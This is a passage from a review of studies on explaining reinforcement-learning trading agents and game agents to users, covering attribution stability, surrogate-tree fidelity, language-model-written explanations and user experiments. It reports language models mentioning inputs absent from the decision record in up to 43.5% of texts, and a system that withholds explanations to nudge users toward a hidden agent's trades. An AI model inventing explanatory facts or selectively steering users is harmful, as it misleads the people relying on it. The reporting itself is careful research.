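where $x$ is today's inputs, $x'$ is any slightly different set of inputs, and $e_x$ and $e_{x'}$ are the two explanations. It is the largest proportional change in the explanation relative to the proportional change in the inputs. If the toy agent's volatility falls by 10%, from 1 to 0.9, its attribution falls by 10% as well, and momentum's falls by 2%. The ratio for this change is about 1.

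On stability, where lower scores are better, Portelli's agents had typical scores between 1.0 and 1.3 with SHAP and about 0.5 with saliency, which takes the slope of the agent's output for each input. Saliency was the most stable method, but Portelli found that it did not do best when inputs were hidden. An explanation can easily be stable without matching the agent, since a chart that showed the same bars every day would get a perfect score of zero whatever the agent did.

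### Comparing attribution methods with one another

Nobody has a correct list of reasons for a neural network's trades, so Portelli also checked whether different methods rank the inputs alike. These methods include integrated gradients and GradientSHAP, which combines ideas from SHAP and integrated gradients. Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two methods as the share of input pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that the rankings are unrelated.

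| Agent | SHAP and integrated gradients | SHAP and GradientSHAP | Integrated gradients and saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| PPO | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| DDPG | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| TD3 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

A tau of 0.62 means that the two methods order about 81% of pairs the same way. DDPG's 0.09 means about 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Both figures overstate the agreement because Portelli compared only inputs that appeared in both methods' top 20. An input that one method ranked third and the other left out of its top 20 did not lower the score.

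Across all inputs, SHAP, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP agreed much better, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.98. This agreement is some evidence against calculation errors, but only weak evidence that the charts are right, because related methods can share a mistake. For example, SHAP and integrated gradients both depend on the developer's choice of starting market.

Trading indicators pose another problem because many are calculated from the same prices and move together. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME each failed a fidelity check in 6% of cases on a housing dataset. On a harder wine-quality dataset with eleven correlated chemical measurements, SHAP failed in 26% of cases and LIME in 20%.

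Even an accurate chart of an agent's "top ten reasons" may omit most of what the agent was responding to. In Portelli's agents, the ten inputs with the highest saliency accounted for only 8.3% to 9.7% of total saliency. By this measure, the chart would leave out more than 90%, and a novice could not tell that from looking at it.

### What someone who learned the tree perfectly would get right

A surrogate's fidelity score is usually the share of situations in which it picks the same action as the agent. For each agent, Portelli fitted a decision tree with 12 to 15 end points, few enough to study in an evening. The score has to beat the simplest baseline, which predicts the agent's most common action every day.

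| Agent | Tree matches agent | Always predicting the commonest action | Extra days right, out of 251 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 48.6% | 33.9% (buy) | 37 |
| PPO | 56.2% | 35.5% (buy) | 52 |
| DDPG | 58.2% | 34.7% (sell) | 59 |
| TD3 | 57.0% | 45.4% (sell) | 29 |

The trees contain real information about the agents, but a user who memorised A2C's tree and applied it without error would still be wrong about the agent on 129 of the 251 days. With DDPG, the best case, the user would be wrong on 105. In a month of 21 trading days, someone who applied TD3's tree perfectly would predict the agent correctly on about 12, compared with nine or ten for someone who knew only that this agent sells a lot. Portelli calls this "credible fidelity", but it is poor for a saver who wants to know what the agent will do tomorrow.

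The predictions also cover only each agent's average action across companies. Portelli averaged each agent's daily outputs for the 30 companies and rounded the result to −1 (sell), 0 (hold) or 1 (buy). An agent that bought heavily into 15 companies and sold out of the other 15 would count as holding, and someone who predicted "hold" would get a point for that day even if they knew nothing about the trades.

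The true figures may be lower. The thesis lists exactly the same mix of buying, holding and selling for the days used to fit the trees and the days used to score them, which suggests that they were the same days, and a tree usually matches the data it was fitted to better than new data. Portelli also reports separate scores for rising and sideways markets, which for A2C are 68.4% and 51.7%. Even if the tree was wrong on all the remaining days, these scores would put the overall figure above the reported 48.6%, so the thesis must have calculated them on some other basis. All the results come from a single training run per agent.

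Counting matches treats every day as equally important, which can be misleading. In *ReShap*, a decision tree matched one Lunar Lander agent's action in 78.0% of situations but earned only 45.6% of its return, while a model based on weighted sums matched the agent in 73.0% of situations and earned 198.4% of its return. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* raises the same concern about trading agents and compares its simple copy with the original by profit instead. However, a copy can earn as much as the agent by making different trades, and a user who learned the copy would then mispredict the agent.

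### Checking the written explanations

Portelli also tested text that language models wrote about the agents' decisions. For each text, the model received a record of one decision, with the market conditions, the action, the reward and a list of the most influential inputs. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each explained 144 decisions, for novices and for experts, under five kinds of prompt, for a total of 4,320 texts. A program picked out every word that looked like the name of an input and checked whether it was on that decision's list. The table shows, for the novice texts, the average share of these mentions that were not on the list.

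| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.5% | 4.4% | 41.9% |
| With worked examples | 9.3% | 14.1% | 25.2% |
| With market history | 5.8% | 25.9% | 20.9% |
| With both | 5.2% | 27.9% | 21.1% |
| "What if" question | 14.7% | 14.1% | 43.5% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier and have since been replaced, so their rates are a poor guide to what a dashboard built today would produce. The effect of the prompts may be more lasting. Portelli concludes that structured prompts improved adherence to the facts compared with the baseline. In the table's results for novice texts, three of the four alternative prompts did improve it for Claude, but all four made it worse for GPT-4o and GPT-5. Including the expert texts, the rate of unlisted mentions rose in 20 of 24 comparisons. GPT-5's most readable texts, the novice ones with worked examples, had about three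 times as many unlisted mentions as its baseline novice texts.

A text can have a low rate and still be false. Suppose a language model wrote that the toy agent "bought mainly because volatility was low, helped by the rising price". In fact, volatility was high and momentum mattered more. Both inputs are on the list, so the sentence scores zero, the best possible rate, as would a text that mentioned no inputs. Portelli acknowledges that the method misses wrong numbers, wrong directions and unjustified causal claims.

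The word list can also be too strict. It contains only the most influential inputs, so a true remark about a minor one counts as an invention. Everyday wording may also fail to match the list, which could explain some of the gap between Claude's baseline rates of 10.6% in texts for experts and 41.9% in texts for novices.

Newer tests check an explanation's claims about each input. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model extracts the rank, direction and value stated for each input. The system compares these with the SHAP table and sends any errors back for correction. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) uses the same three comparisons to calculate accuracy scores. The sentence about the toy agent would score two out of two for direction, one out of two for value and zero out of two for rank. These scores describe its errors much better than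 a single score of zero.

Tests should pay particular attention to whether an explanation gets the direction of each feature's effect right. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* raises the possibility that language models reverse attributions that seem counterintuitive. A model trained on a lot of financial writing might well say that high volatility discouraged the toy agent from buying, when the chart shows that it encouraged the agent to buy. In a related case, where language models classified financial records themselves, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) found that their accounts of a feature's direction sometimes contradicted SHAP, and suggests that the models relied on the features' names instead of patterns in the data.

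All these scores compare the text with SHAP, not with the agent. If the developer chose an unsuitable starting market for SHAP, a text can repeat the resulting error and still score 100%. Having another language model make the whole judgement does not solve this. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), language models' ratings of faithfulness followed measures of stability more closely than they followed the results of a test that removed important inputs, though this may be partly because the models rated SHAP higher than LIME.

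### How fidelity limits understanding

Fidelity scores are most useful as an upper limit on how well, on average, users can predict the agent from the explanation alone. Users who also watch the agent trade for a few months might do better. The limit doesn't apply to knowledge of the market. *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026) found that an input's contribution to a model's output is related to, but distinct from, its contribution to the portfolio's results.

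How close people come to the limit depends on how well they can read the explanation. A printout of every number in the agent's network would have perfect fidelity but be useless to nearly everyone. Portelli's trees are far more readable, but users will still make some mistakes with them. Suppose users read TD3's tree correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are split evenly between the other two actions. They would then predict the agent correctly on about 50% of days, compared with 57% for a perfect reader and 45% for someone who always says "sell". If they read the tree correctly less than about two-thirds of the time, they would do better to always say "sell". To find out how accurately people read the tree, researchers would have to give it to them and score their answers.

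## Studies of people shown explanations of trading agents

No published study seems to have given people an explanation of a trading agent and then scored how well they could predict what the agent would do. A literature search found only one study that showed people explanations of a reinforcement-learning trading agent, the user study in Portelli's thesis, and it collected ratings instead of testing comprehension. Two experiments from Japan are similar, but they hid the trading agent from participants and used it to help choose which explanations to show them.

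### The Malta user study

Portelli recruited the twelve participants through local academic and professional contacts and did not pay them. All had some link to finance. Ten were under 35, and nine said they were moderately or very confident in reading technical indicators. Only two had used an automated trading service.

Participants answered questions about their background, went through seven cards and then filled in a final questionnaire. On each card they first tried to understand the chart, then read the accompanying text. They rated five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and said whether the chart or the text was easier to understand.

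One card showed how the influence of several indicators on PPO's returns changed over the months, and another showed a decision tree fitted to TD3. Two cards broke down the rewards of TD3 and DDPG by indicator, one showed how steadily DDPG relied on each indicator, and one compared all four agents. The last card showed the price history of the Dow Jones index from 2009 to 2021, which is about the market rather than any agent.

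The texts were difficult to read, although they were meant for novices. The one about PPO opened with "sustained negative pressure, led by DIS cci 30", which refers to a 30-day momentum indicator for Disney's shares. The first test in the tree was whether the same kind of indicator was above 0.144. Traders usually see that indicator on a scale where readings of 100 or more are notable, but the agent's inputs had been rescaled, and some participants said the thresholds confused them.

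Overall, participants rated the explanations 4.08 out of 5 for clarity, 3.92 for actionability (whether people felt they could act on them) and 3.75 for trust. For the individual cards, the thesis reports 4.38 for clarity but only 3.13 for trust, a measure that included the statement "I would trust this explanation in a real trading scenario". Eleven of the twelve participants wanted charts and text together in a real trading assistant, and the twelfth wanted text alone. In their comments, participants said that the text gave the charts context and that beginners needed simpler wording. Several said they would use such an assistant, but some of them only alongside their own research.

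### Ratings without right answers

One card had a bar chart showing that a signal from Coca-Cola's share price added 0.14 to DDPG's reward and a signal from Salesforce's subtracted 0.12. Participants rated the statement "I could follow which stocks or features had the biggest effect", but they did not have to name those stocks or features.

The researchers could have used the tree card to ask a harder question, such as what the tree does when the momentum indicator is at 0.3 and turbulence (a measure of unusual market movements) is at 0.1. In that case it buys, whatever the third indicator shows. Nine participants agreed that they could follow the model's decision process, but the researchers didn't ask them to use it to work out a decision.

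The comments on the stability card come closest to evidence of comprehension. Participants picked out the upper Bollinger bands, lines drawn above a share's recent average price, as especially steady influences on DDPG. This matches the chart, but participants had just read the same thing in the card's text.

Afterwards, eleven of the twelve participants agreed that they could understand what influenced each trading action, but no card had shown them an individual trade. Only the tree card dealt with buying, holding and selling, and that tree matched TD3 on 57% of days. So their agreement can hardly reflect knowledge of why the agents made particular trades.

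Portelli uses ratings of clarity and transparency as a proxy for understanding. This is risky because, in experiments with game-playing agents, people's ratings were only weakly related to their accuracy.

The study's introduction told participants that PPO "tends to make steady, balanced decisions and avoids large swings". In the test period, however, Portelli's PPO agent fell 22.67% from its peak, while the worst falls of the other three agents were between 7.60% and 8.76%. Someone who believed the introduction could have chosen PPO as the safest of the four, and a comprehension test might have revealed the discrepancy. The card comparing the agents did ask which one seemed most "understandable or balanced", and participants' answers were spread across all four, but the study didn't count any answer as a mistake.

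The study also cannot show whether the explanations caused over-trust. Most participants gave a 4 or 5 to the statement that the explanations had increased their confidence in the AI's decisions. But they never accepted or rejected a trade, so there is no behaviour to compare with the agents' performance.

### What twelve people and one order can support

Participants always saw the chart before the text. Eleven gave a 4 or 5 to the statement that seeing both had improved their understanding, but a second look at the chart might have helped just as much. To test this, Portelli would have needed to show some participants the text first and others only the chart or only the text. The study also had no group without explanations to compare the ratings with. Every statement was worded favourably ("was clear", "helped me"), which tends to raise scores because some people agree with whatever they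 read.

With twelve people, small differences mean little. If four people rated trust one point lower than clarity and the rest rated them equally, that would produce the gap between the average scores of 4.08 for clarity and 3.75 for trust. The preference for charts and text together, shared by eleven of the twelve, is much stronger. In a random sample, that result would imply that between about 62% and nearly 100% of the wider group shared the preference. The twelve were not a random sample, however, and Portelli calls the findings indicative rather than generalisable.

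A more basic problem is that the thesis is inconsistent about its counts. In the main text, eight of the twelve found the decision tree easier to understand as a chart than as text, but in the appendix only two did, and nine found the two equally easy. The table gives the main text's count first and the appendix's second.

| Card | Chart easier | Text easier | Both equally | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
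| PPO's indicators over time | 0 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 9 / 9 | 1 / 1 |
| TD3's decision tree | 8 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 9 | 0 / 0 |
| TD3's rewards over time | 4 / 1 | 2 / 3 | 4 / 7 | 2 / 1 |
| DDPG's stability | 5 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 5 / 8 | 0 / 0 |
| DDPG's rewards | 5 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 6 / 8 | 0 / 0 |
| Dow Jones history | 3 / 3 | 1 / 2 | 8 / 7 | 0 / 0 |
| Four agents compared | 4 / 4 | 3 / 2 | 5 / 6 | 0 / 0 |

The two sets of counts match for only one card, so the finding about the tree, which would have been a useful hint for designers, can't be relied on. In both versions, "both equally" is the most common answer overall, and the preference for a combined assistant is eleven to one.

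The cards' low trust score of 3.13 is also doubtful. Only the first card asked about trust in real trading, and the appendix lists two people who strongly agreed, seven who agreed and three who were neutral, which averages 3.92. One other card asked about trust, and most participants agreed there too, so the two together could not average 3.13. Portelli concludes that people found the material easy to follow but were cautious about relying on it. The counts from the first card don't support this, since nine people said they would trust the explanation and eight said it was clear.

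### Experiments with a hidden trading agent

The Japanese experiments had many more participants and recorded what people did. Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI*, had crowdworkers trade one company's shares for 60 simulated days. A program predicted whether the price would rise by more than 2%, fall by more than 2% or stay in between. For each day's price chart, a language model wrote two sentences supporting each outcome. Three heat maps, one per outcome, marked the parts of the chart that influenced the program's prediction.

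Each day had fluent explanations for a rise, a fall and no change, whatever the price then did. In a first experiment, with 31 to 41 people in each group, some saw all nine explanations and others saw only those for the most likely outcome. When the predictor was right 75% of the time, people who saw only the matching explanations made more money. When it was right a third of the time, which is no better than chance, those who saw all nine did better. Fukuchi and Yamada think that seeing the full set made people rely less on the prediction, which would explain both results.

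They then added a reinforcement-learning agent that decided each day how many shares to hold. Participants did not see its decision. Instead, a second program predicted how many shares the participant would hold after seeing each possible combination of explanations, and showed the combination

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x} \left| \mathbb{E}[d_{\text{user}} \mid x] - \mathbb{E}[d_{\text{agent}}] \right|$$

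where $x$ is a combination of explanations, $d_{\text{user}}$ is the participant's holding and $d_{\text{agent}}$ is the agent's. Suppose the agent wants 300 shares. If the participant would probably hold 100 after reading reasons for both a rise and a fall, but 250 after reading only the reasons for a rise, the program leaves out the reasons for a fall.

With the more accurate predictor, this moved people's holdings closer to the agent's. But these people had never seen the agent, and the explanations they were given described a different program, so close agreement with an agent doesn't show that someone understands it. Fukuchi and Yamada's six comprehension questions checked only whether people understood the task.

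In *Dynamic Explanation Emphasis in Human-XAI Interaction with Communication Robot* (2024), the same researchers had a small robot read the explanations aloud, stressing some by raising its voice, swinging an arm and lighting up its eyes. Participants started with a million virtual yen and traded for 45 days. The 51 people whom the robot steered towards the hidden agent made 11,400 yen on average, while the 88 whose robot chose its emphasis partly at random made 15,200. That difference could easily be due to chance, because individual results varied widely. The agent alone would have made 90,000 yen.

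*Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (2024) sorts those 51 people into four groups by how they traded. Sixteen stayed close to the agent and earned the most. Fourteen broadly followed it but were slow to sell when it cut its holdings sharply. They earned less than the third group, ten cautious people who traded little. The remaining eleven at first tended to do the opposite of what the agent chose.

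Fukuchi and Yamada describe these eleven as under-trusting. They would have done better by following the agent, but they could not see its decisions. They may have distrusted the robot or had their own plan, such as buying after a fall. Profit and agreement with the agent don't show which. Asking people what they thought the system was recommending would have helped.

Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023) compared three styles of explanation for non-experts making stock-trading decisions with AI advice. They focused on appropriate trust, meaning that people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. This matters to savers, but it is a different skill from predicting what a trading agent will do.

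### Agents without user tests

Most work on trading agents does not include explanations or test them on people. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning in the Financial World*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Kendić (2025) trained two kinds of agent on each of the thirty Dow Jones companies. Their average returns were 15.06% and 14.11%, compared with 4.62% for buying and holding. The thesis contains no explanations, dashboard or user test, so readers can judge the agents only by their results.

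Those results are easy to misread because each agent could invest its whole $10,000, while the buy-and-hold investor bought only ten shares and kept the rest in cash. For Apple, buy-and-hold made $718.96, or 7.19%, compared with 11.75% for one of the agents. The "price change" column lists Apple's rise as 71.90%, but that figure is the gain in dollars per share, mislabeled as a percentage. Apple's shares cost roughly $180 when the test began, so the real rise was about 40%, and anyone who had put all the money into Apple would have easily beaten that agent. Kendić acknowledges that the ten-share limit may explain part of the agents' lead.

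De la Rica Escudero and colleagues did produce explanations, and they write that their method "enhances the investor's trust in the model" and lets investors rely on it confidently. But the investor they describe is imaginary, the same one who remembered the good news about Alibaba. They call for studies with real investors and for an interface that non-technical investors could use. They also suggest that investors' reactions could be used as feedback to train the agent. That feedback would need checking first, because an investor who misread a chart would pass the mistake on to the agent.

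## Controlled experiments with learning agents in games and driving

Researchers have tested how well people understand learning agents in games and simulated driving, but such tests are missing for trading agents. Games make this testing easy because an experimenter can choose an agent's goal or plant a fault in it, then mark people's answers right or wrong. Most participants had no machine-learning training.

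Some of these tests use forward prediction, in which people say what the agent will do next. Others use goal identification, in which people pick the reward that the agent learned to maximise, or fault detection, in which they work out when or why it goes wrong. Most studies had relied on forward prediction when Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked people to name an agent's goal instead. (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning.)

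### A strategy game with two kinds of explanation

In 2019, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* reported an experiment with 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom was majoring in computer science or had taken an AI course. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas of a map. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage. At each of 14 decisions, people predicted which area it would attack and then saw what it did.

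A control group got no explanation. Other groups saw saliency maps, reward bars or both. On the saliency maps, brighter areas had more influence on the agent's estimates. The reward bars split the agent's forecast of its future score into parts, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. At the end of the session, everyone wrote down how they thought the agent made its decisions, and the researchers graded these descriptions, mainly on four basic ideas.

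Only the people who had seen both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than the control group. The reward bars also helped people notice a flaw in the agent's forecasts. While learning, the agent had sometimes attacked friendly objects as it tried out random actions. Its forecasts still included penalties for these attacks after it had stopped making them. Only eight people noticed this, about one in eight of those who saw the bars, but nobody noticed it without them. A trading agent that made random trades while learning could overestimate its future fees in the same way, and a breakdown of its forecasts would be a good place to look for the error.

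More explanation helped people describe the agent, but sometimes made it harder for them to predict what it would do next. No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions. At four of them, at least three-quarters of the control group predicted correctly without any explanation. At three others, the control group did best and the group with both explanations did worst. At one of these three, a control participant correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some people with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

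### Explanations that improved prediction

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2020), Madumal, Miller and colleagues let people choose which questions to ask. Their agent played a reduced version of StarCraft II, a strategy game about building bases and armies, with four possible actions. They divided 120 crowdworkers into four groups of 30 and showed them five short clips. People given causal explanations could ask why the agent had taken one action or why it had not taken another. A typical answer was that the agent built supply depots instead of barracks because it needed more depots to reach its goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

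Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| List of relevant variables | 8.97 |
| Detailed causal explanation | 10.20 |
| Short causal explanation | 10.90 |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8, and people without explanations scored barely higher. The averages hardly change if "I don't know" earns nothing, and they correspond to about 5.5 correct predictions out of eight with short causal explanations and 4.2 without any. The explanations therefore added a little over one correct answer in eight. This gain is statistically significant but leaves a lot of room for improvement. In a separate computer test, a program that used the causal model predicted about 95% of the agent's actions.

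Madumal and colleagues found no significant difference in trust, or in how well people said they understood the agent. They had also expected that people who understood the agent better would trust it more.

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an explanation could correct a mistaken belief. In the game, an agent walks to a green square past coloured shapes, some of which carry a penalty. Participants had to predict whether the agent would go up or down. The researchers made everyone's first prediction wrong by choosing the dangerous shape only after each person had answered. After that, the dangerous shape stayed the same.

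To produce the explanations, the researchers trained a separate model for each source of reward or penalty, which estimated how strongly that source affected each position on the grid. A program compared the agent's route with the alternative and described the difference in a sentence, for example that the route down passed close to dangerous blue obstacles and going up felt safer. Other groups saw a heat map of the agent's expected return from each position, a comparison of the average Q-values along the two routes, or only the correct answer.

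| Explanation | People who got both later predictions right |
|---|---|
| Sentence about the danger | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Average Q-values | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Heat map | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| Correct answer only | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Guessing would get both right 25% of the time. People did significantly better with the sentence than with the correct answer alone, but its lead over the Q-values was only four people and could be chance. The abstract's claim that people predicted better with it than with other standard types of explanation is too strong.

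The sentence also worked because there was little to explain. Anyone who remembered that blue was dangerous could answer the remaining questions. Alabdulkarim and colleagues built a version for a more complex game with 15 sources of reward, but they checked it only by computer.

### The format people preferred and the one that worked

The explanations in these experiments differed in both content and format, but Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, kept the content the same. They showed 231 crowdworkers a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway and gave each person one explanation of its complete policy: a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified text with indentation, or a short computer program. The researchers took the policy, a tree with three levels of questions,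 from a collection that people had specified for earlier work. Because the policy was itself a tree, all four formats described it exactly, unlike trees that only approximate a neural network.

Participants watched four eight-second videos and chose what the car would do next from five options. They then repeated the task with the explanation in front of them. Each time, they also rated their confidence. The main score was

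$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i^{\text{after}}\,\delta_i^{\text{after}} - \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i^{\text{before}}\,\delta_i^{\text{before}}$$

where $\delta_i$ is 1 if prediction $i$ is right and −1 if it is wrong, and $c_i$ is the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Suppose someone starts with two right and two wrong answers, all at a confidence of 0.6. Their "before" total is zero. With the explanation, they get three right and one wrong, all at 0.8, for a total of 1.6. Their score is 1.6, the amount by which they improved. Added confidence raises the score when it goes to right answers and lowers it when it goes to wrong ones.

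People with the tree scored about 2.5 points higher than people with the simplified text, and people with the program scored about 1.4 points higher. People with the tree also made more than one extra correct prediction out of four compared with people given either text. Yet people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the formats.

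The tree's advantage over simplified text was smaller among people with little computing experience. But only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computing experience, so programmers alone are unlikely to explain the overall result. A designer who chose the format that savers said was most useful could easily make them worse at predicting the agent.

Tambwekar and Gombolay also varied participants' first impression of the car. Before making predictions, participants in half of the conditions watched a video of the car reaching a finish line, and those in the other half watched it crash, with the same policy in both cases. People who saw the crash had a less favourable attitude afterwards, but they predicted the car's behaviour no worse. A saver whose first week with a trading agent ends in a loss may well likewise dislike the agent without understanding it any less.

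In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues found the opposite preference. They showed ten computing students with little or no knowledge of reinforcement learning an explanation dashboard and a text that listed every condition under which the agent took an action. All ten preferred the dashboard, and some gave up on the text halfway through. When students did finish the text, they interpreted both explanations correctly, so the study gives evidence more about effort than comprehension.

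The length of the texts probably explains much of the disagreement. A tree with three levels of yes-or-no questions has at most eight outcomes, which fit into a readable paragraph, while the texts in the dashboard study could be very long. A description of a trading agent with dozens of indicators would be closer in length to those texts, unless the agent's developers simplified the policy so much that the description became inaccurate.

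### Naming the agent's goal

Someone can predict an agent's next move without knowing its goal. Towers and colleagues tested people's knowledge of the goal using Ms. Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue and lets the player eat them. The researchers trained four agents on different rewards. One earned a point for every dot, and another earned a point for every energy pill and blue ghost. A third earned half a point for each time step it survived, while the fourth lost half a point for each step and so learned to die quickly.

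The 100 participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation, and picked the agent's goal from the four. Each person answered four questions with each of these formats:

- a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training
- a chart and description of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps
- a sentence describing its next action
- a saliency map.

In the table, "confident" covers answers that people marked as confident or very confident. People also rated from 1 to 5 how well each explanation helped them understand the goal.

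| Explanation | Correct answers | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Guessing would get 25% of the questions right on average. With the video, 44 people got at least three of their four questions right, compared with five to nine people for each of the other formats, where about five would have done so by guessing.

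The 34.9% for expected rewards depends heavily on the agent that learned to die. People identified its goal 50.5% of the time, which leaves an average of about 30% for the other three. This agent was the only one with negative rewards, so someone who looked only for a minus sign could identify its goal every time. They could then rule that goal out for the other agents and guess among the remaining three, which would give 50% overall. The participants did much worse, so many of them evidently missed the minus sign or didn't know how to use it.

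The sentence about the next action also did well on only one goal, survival, which people identified 46.5% of the time. But they chose survival on 36% of all questions with this format, whatever the agent's real goal, so much of that apparent success came from a tendency to pick survival. Towers and colleagues suggest that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to stay alive. Savers may similarly prefer to believe that a trading agent is simply trying to make money. If so, they would seem to understand any test agent that really had that goal.

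Saliency maps misled people more consistently, and the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. A saliency map shows which parts of the input the network is sensitive to, but people have to guess what purpose that sensitivity serves. The same problem arises with the toy trading agent described earlier. A saver who sees that volatility influenced its decision might conclude that the agent is cautious, when it actually buys more readily in volatile markets.

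The video let people watch an agent behave, and nobody in the experiment saw an ordinary recording of the agent playing for comparison, so these results don't show that the video was a good explanation in itself. Towers had helped develop three of the four formats, including the two that did best. Some participants said the instructions or explanations confused them, so better instructions might have raised the low scores. The survey also had no attention checks after the opening questions.

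### Confidence and ratings as a guide to accuracy

Across all four formats, people were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, but only 38% of those were right. They rated the sentence about the next action almost as highly for understanding as the video, but were 24 percentage points less accurate with it. Towers and colleagues found only a weak link between confidence and accuracy, and no link between most of the overall ratings and accuracy.

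The video was a partial exception. Excluding the five answers that people marked "very unconfident", accuracy rose from 31% for unconfident answers to 60% for very confident ones. With the sentence about the next action, very confident answers were right only 21% of the time. Confidence seems to have tracked accuracy when the explanation gave people useful information. When it didn't, people were often confident anyway, so a user in that position could not tell from their own confidence that the explanation had failed.

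Some evidence points the other way. In the experiment by Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 89% of the people whose comments described the explanation as useful got both predictions right. But they wrote their comments after seeing the correct answers, so they may have called the explanation useful because they knew they had done well. A saver looking at a single trade would not know that.

The results of the other experiments are closer to those of Towers and colleagues. Causal explanations improved people's predictions in StarCraft II but did not make them feel they understood the agent better, and in the driving study people gave higher ratings to the format that helped them less. Towers and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments, by Yael Septon's and Tobias Huber's teams, in which people were confident but performed poorly. Together, these studies are strong evidence against measuring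 comprehension with ratings such as those in Portelli's trading study.

### Finding out why an agent fails

The largest improvement came from an experiment on fault detection. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, showed 70 people four videos of an agent failing to make coffee in a simulated world with strange recipes. The researchers had changed an object in the world in each video. Participants chose the object from four options and what had happened to it from four descriptions, so only one of 16 possible answers was right.

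Everyone saw the video and four snapshots. For 37 people, each snapshot also came with a generated picture of how the scene would have had to look for the agent to choose the right action. To produce it, the researchers used a world model, a network that learns how the scene changes after each action. They also trained a second one that worked backwards from the scene the right action would have led to and reconstructed the earlier scene.

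| What had changed | Correct with expected scenes | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Needed object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Needed object blocked | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Needed object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

People with the extra pictures were just as fast and found the task less demanding. But the task suited the explanation unusually well. Singh and colleagues had deliberately trained their agents in a world that never changed, so the generated picture showed roughly what the world looked like before the researchers altered it. Participants could therefore find the fault by comparing two pictures.

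The explanations also raised people's satisfaction and trust, even though every agent they saw had failed. Perhaps people trusted the error report, which was trustworthy, or perhaps they felt better about an agent whose mistakes made sense. The questionnaire cannot separate these two possibilities. The difference matters a great deal to savers, because understanding why an agent lost money is a poor reason to give it more.

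*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) let participants act on what they had learned. The participants had played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours. In each round, they defended a base and could hand some of their soldiers to an agent. The researchers had built failures into the agents that affected about a third of the rounds. One agent, for example, stopped attacking whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers.

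After seeing explanations, people were better at judging when to use the agent, and their results improved. Some positioned their own soldiers to draw enemies out of the area that triggered the failure. Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement without explanations. Savers need a similar ability to judge when to leave an agent alone and when to step in. However, the training was far more thorough than any dashboard offers. An experimenter led people through the screen and had them read explanations aloud and say what they meant.

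Even so, wrong beliefs were hard to shift. Some people dismissed the agent as terrible after a few failures. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. One planted behaviour was to move towards the enemies without attacking, and people described their agents as "scared" or "overwhelmed". Their experience with ordinary computer games had given them the wrong expectations of a game-playing program.

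An agent that gives advice is the closest to a trading application with a confirm button. In *ADESSE*, Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues had 28 people play a taxi driver while an agent recommended where to go next. The agent had learned from records of New York taxi trips and based its advice on a forecast of where passengers would be. Each person played once with a heat map with arrows showing what the agent would recommend from every position, and once with five saliency maps made with LIME.

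With the arrows, people were more satisfied and took 39 seconds per decision instead of 53. They also earned 98 points instead of 90. The abstract presents this increase as a finding, but it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.08). The experiment had no comprehension test and no round without explanations, so people might have earned more simply because the arrows made the advice easier to follow. The same doubt would apply if a saver's profits rose after a dashboard redesign.

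### Which format for which question

The experiments used different agents and different people, so their scores can't be compared directly. But within each experiment, some formats clearly helped more than others.

| What people had to do | What helped | What helped little or not at all |
|---|---|---|
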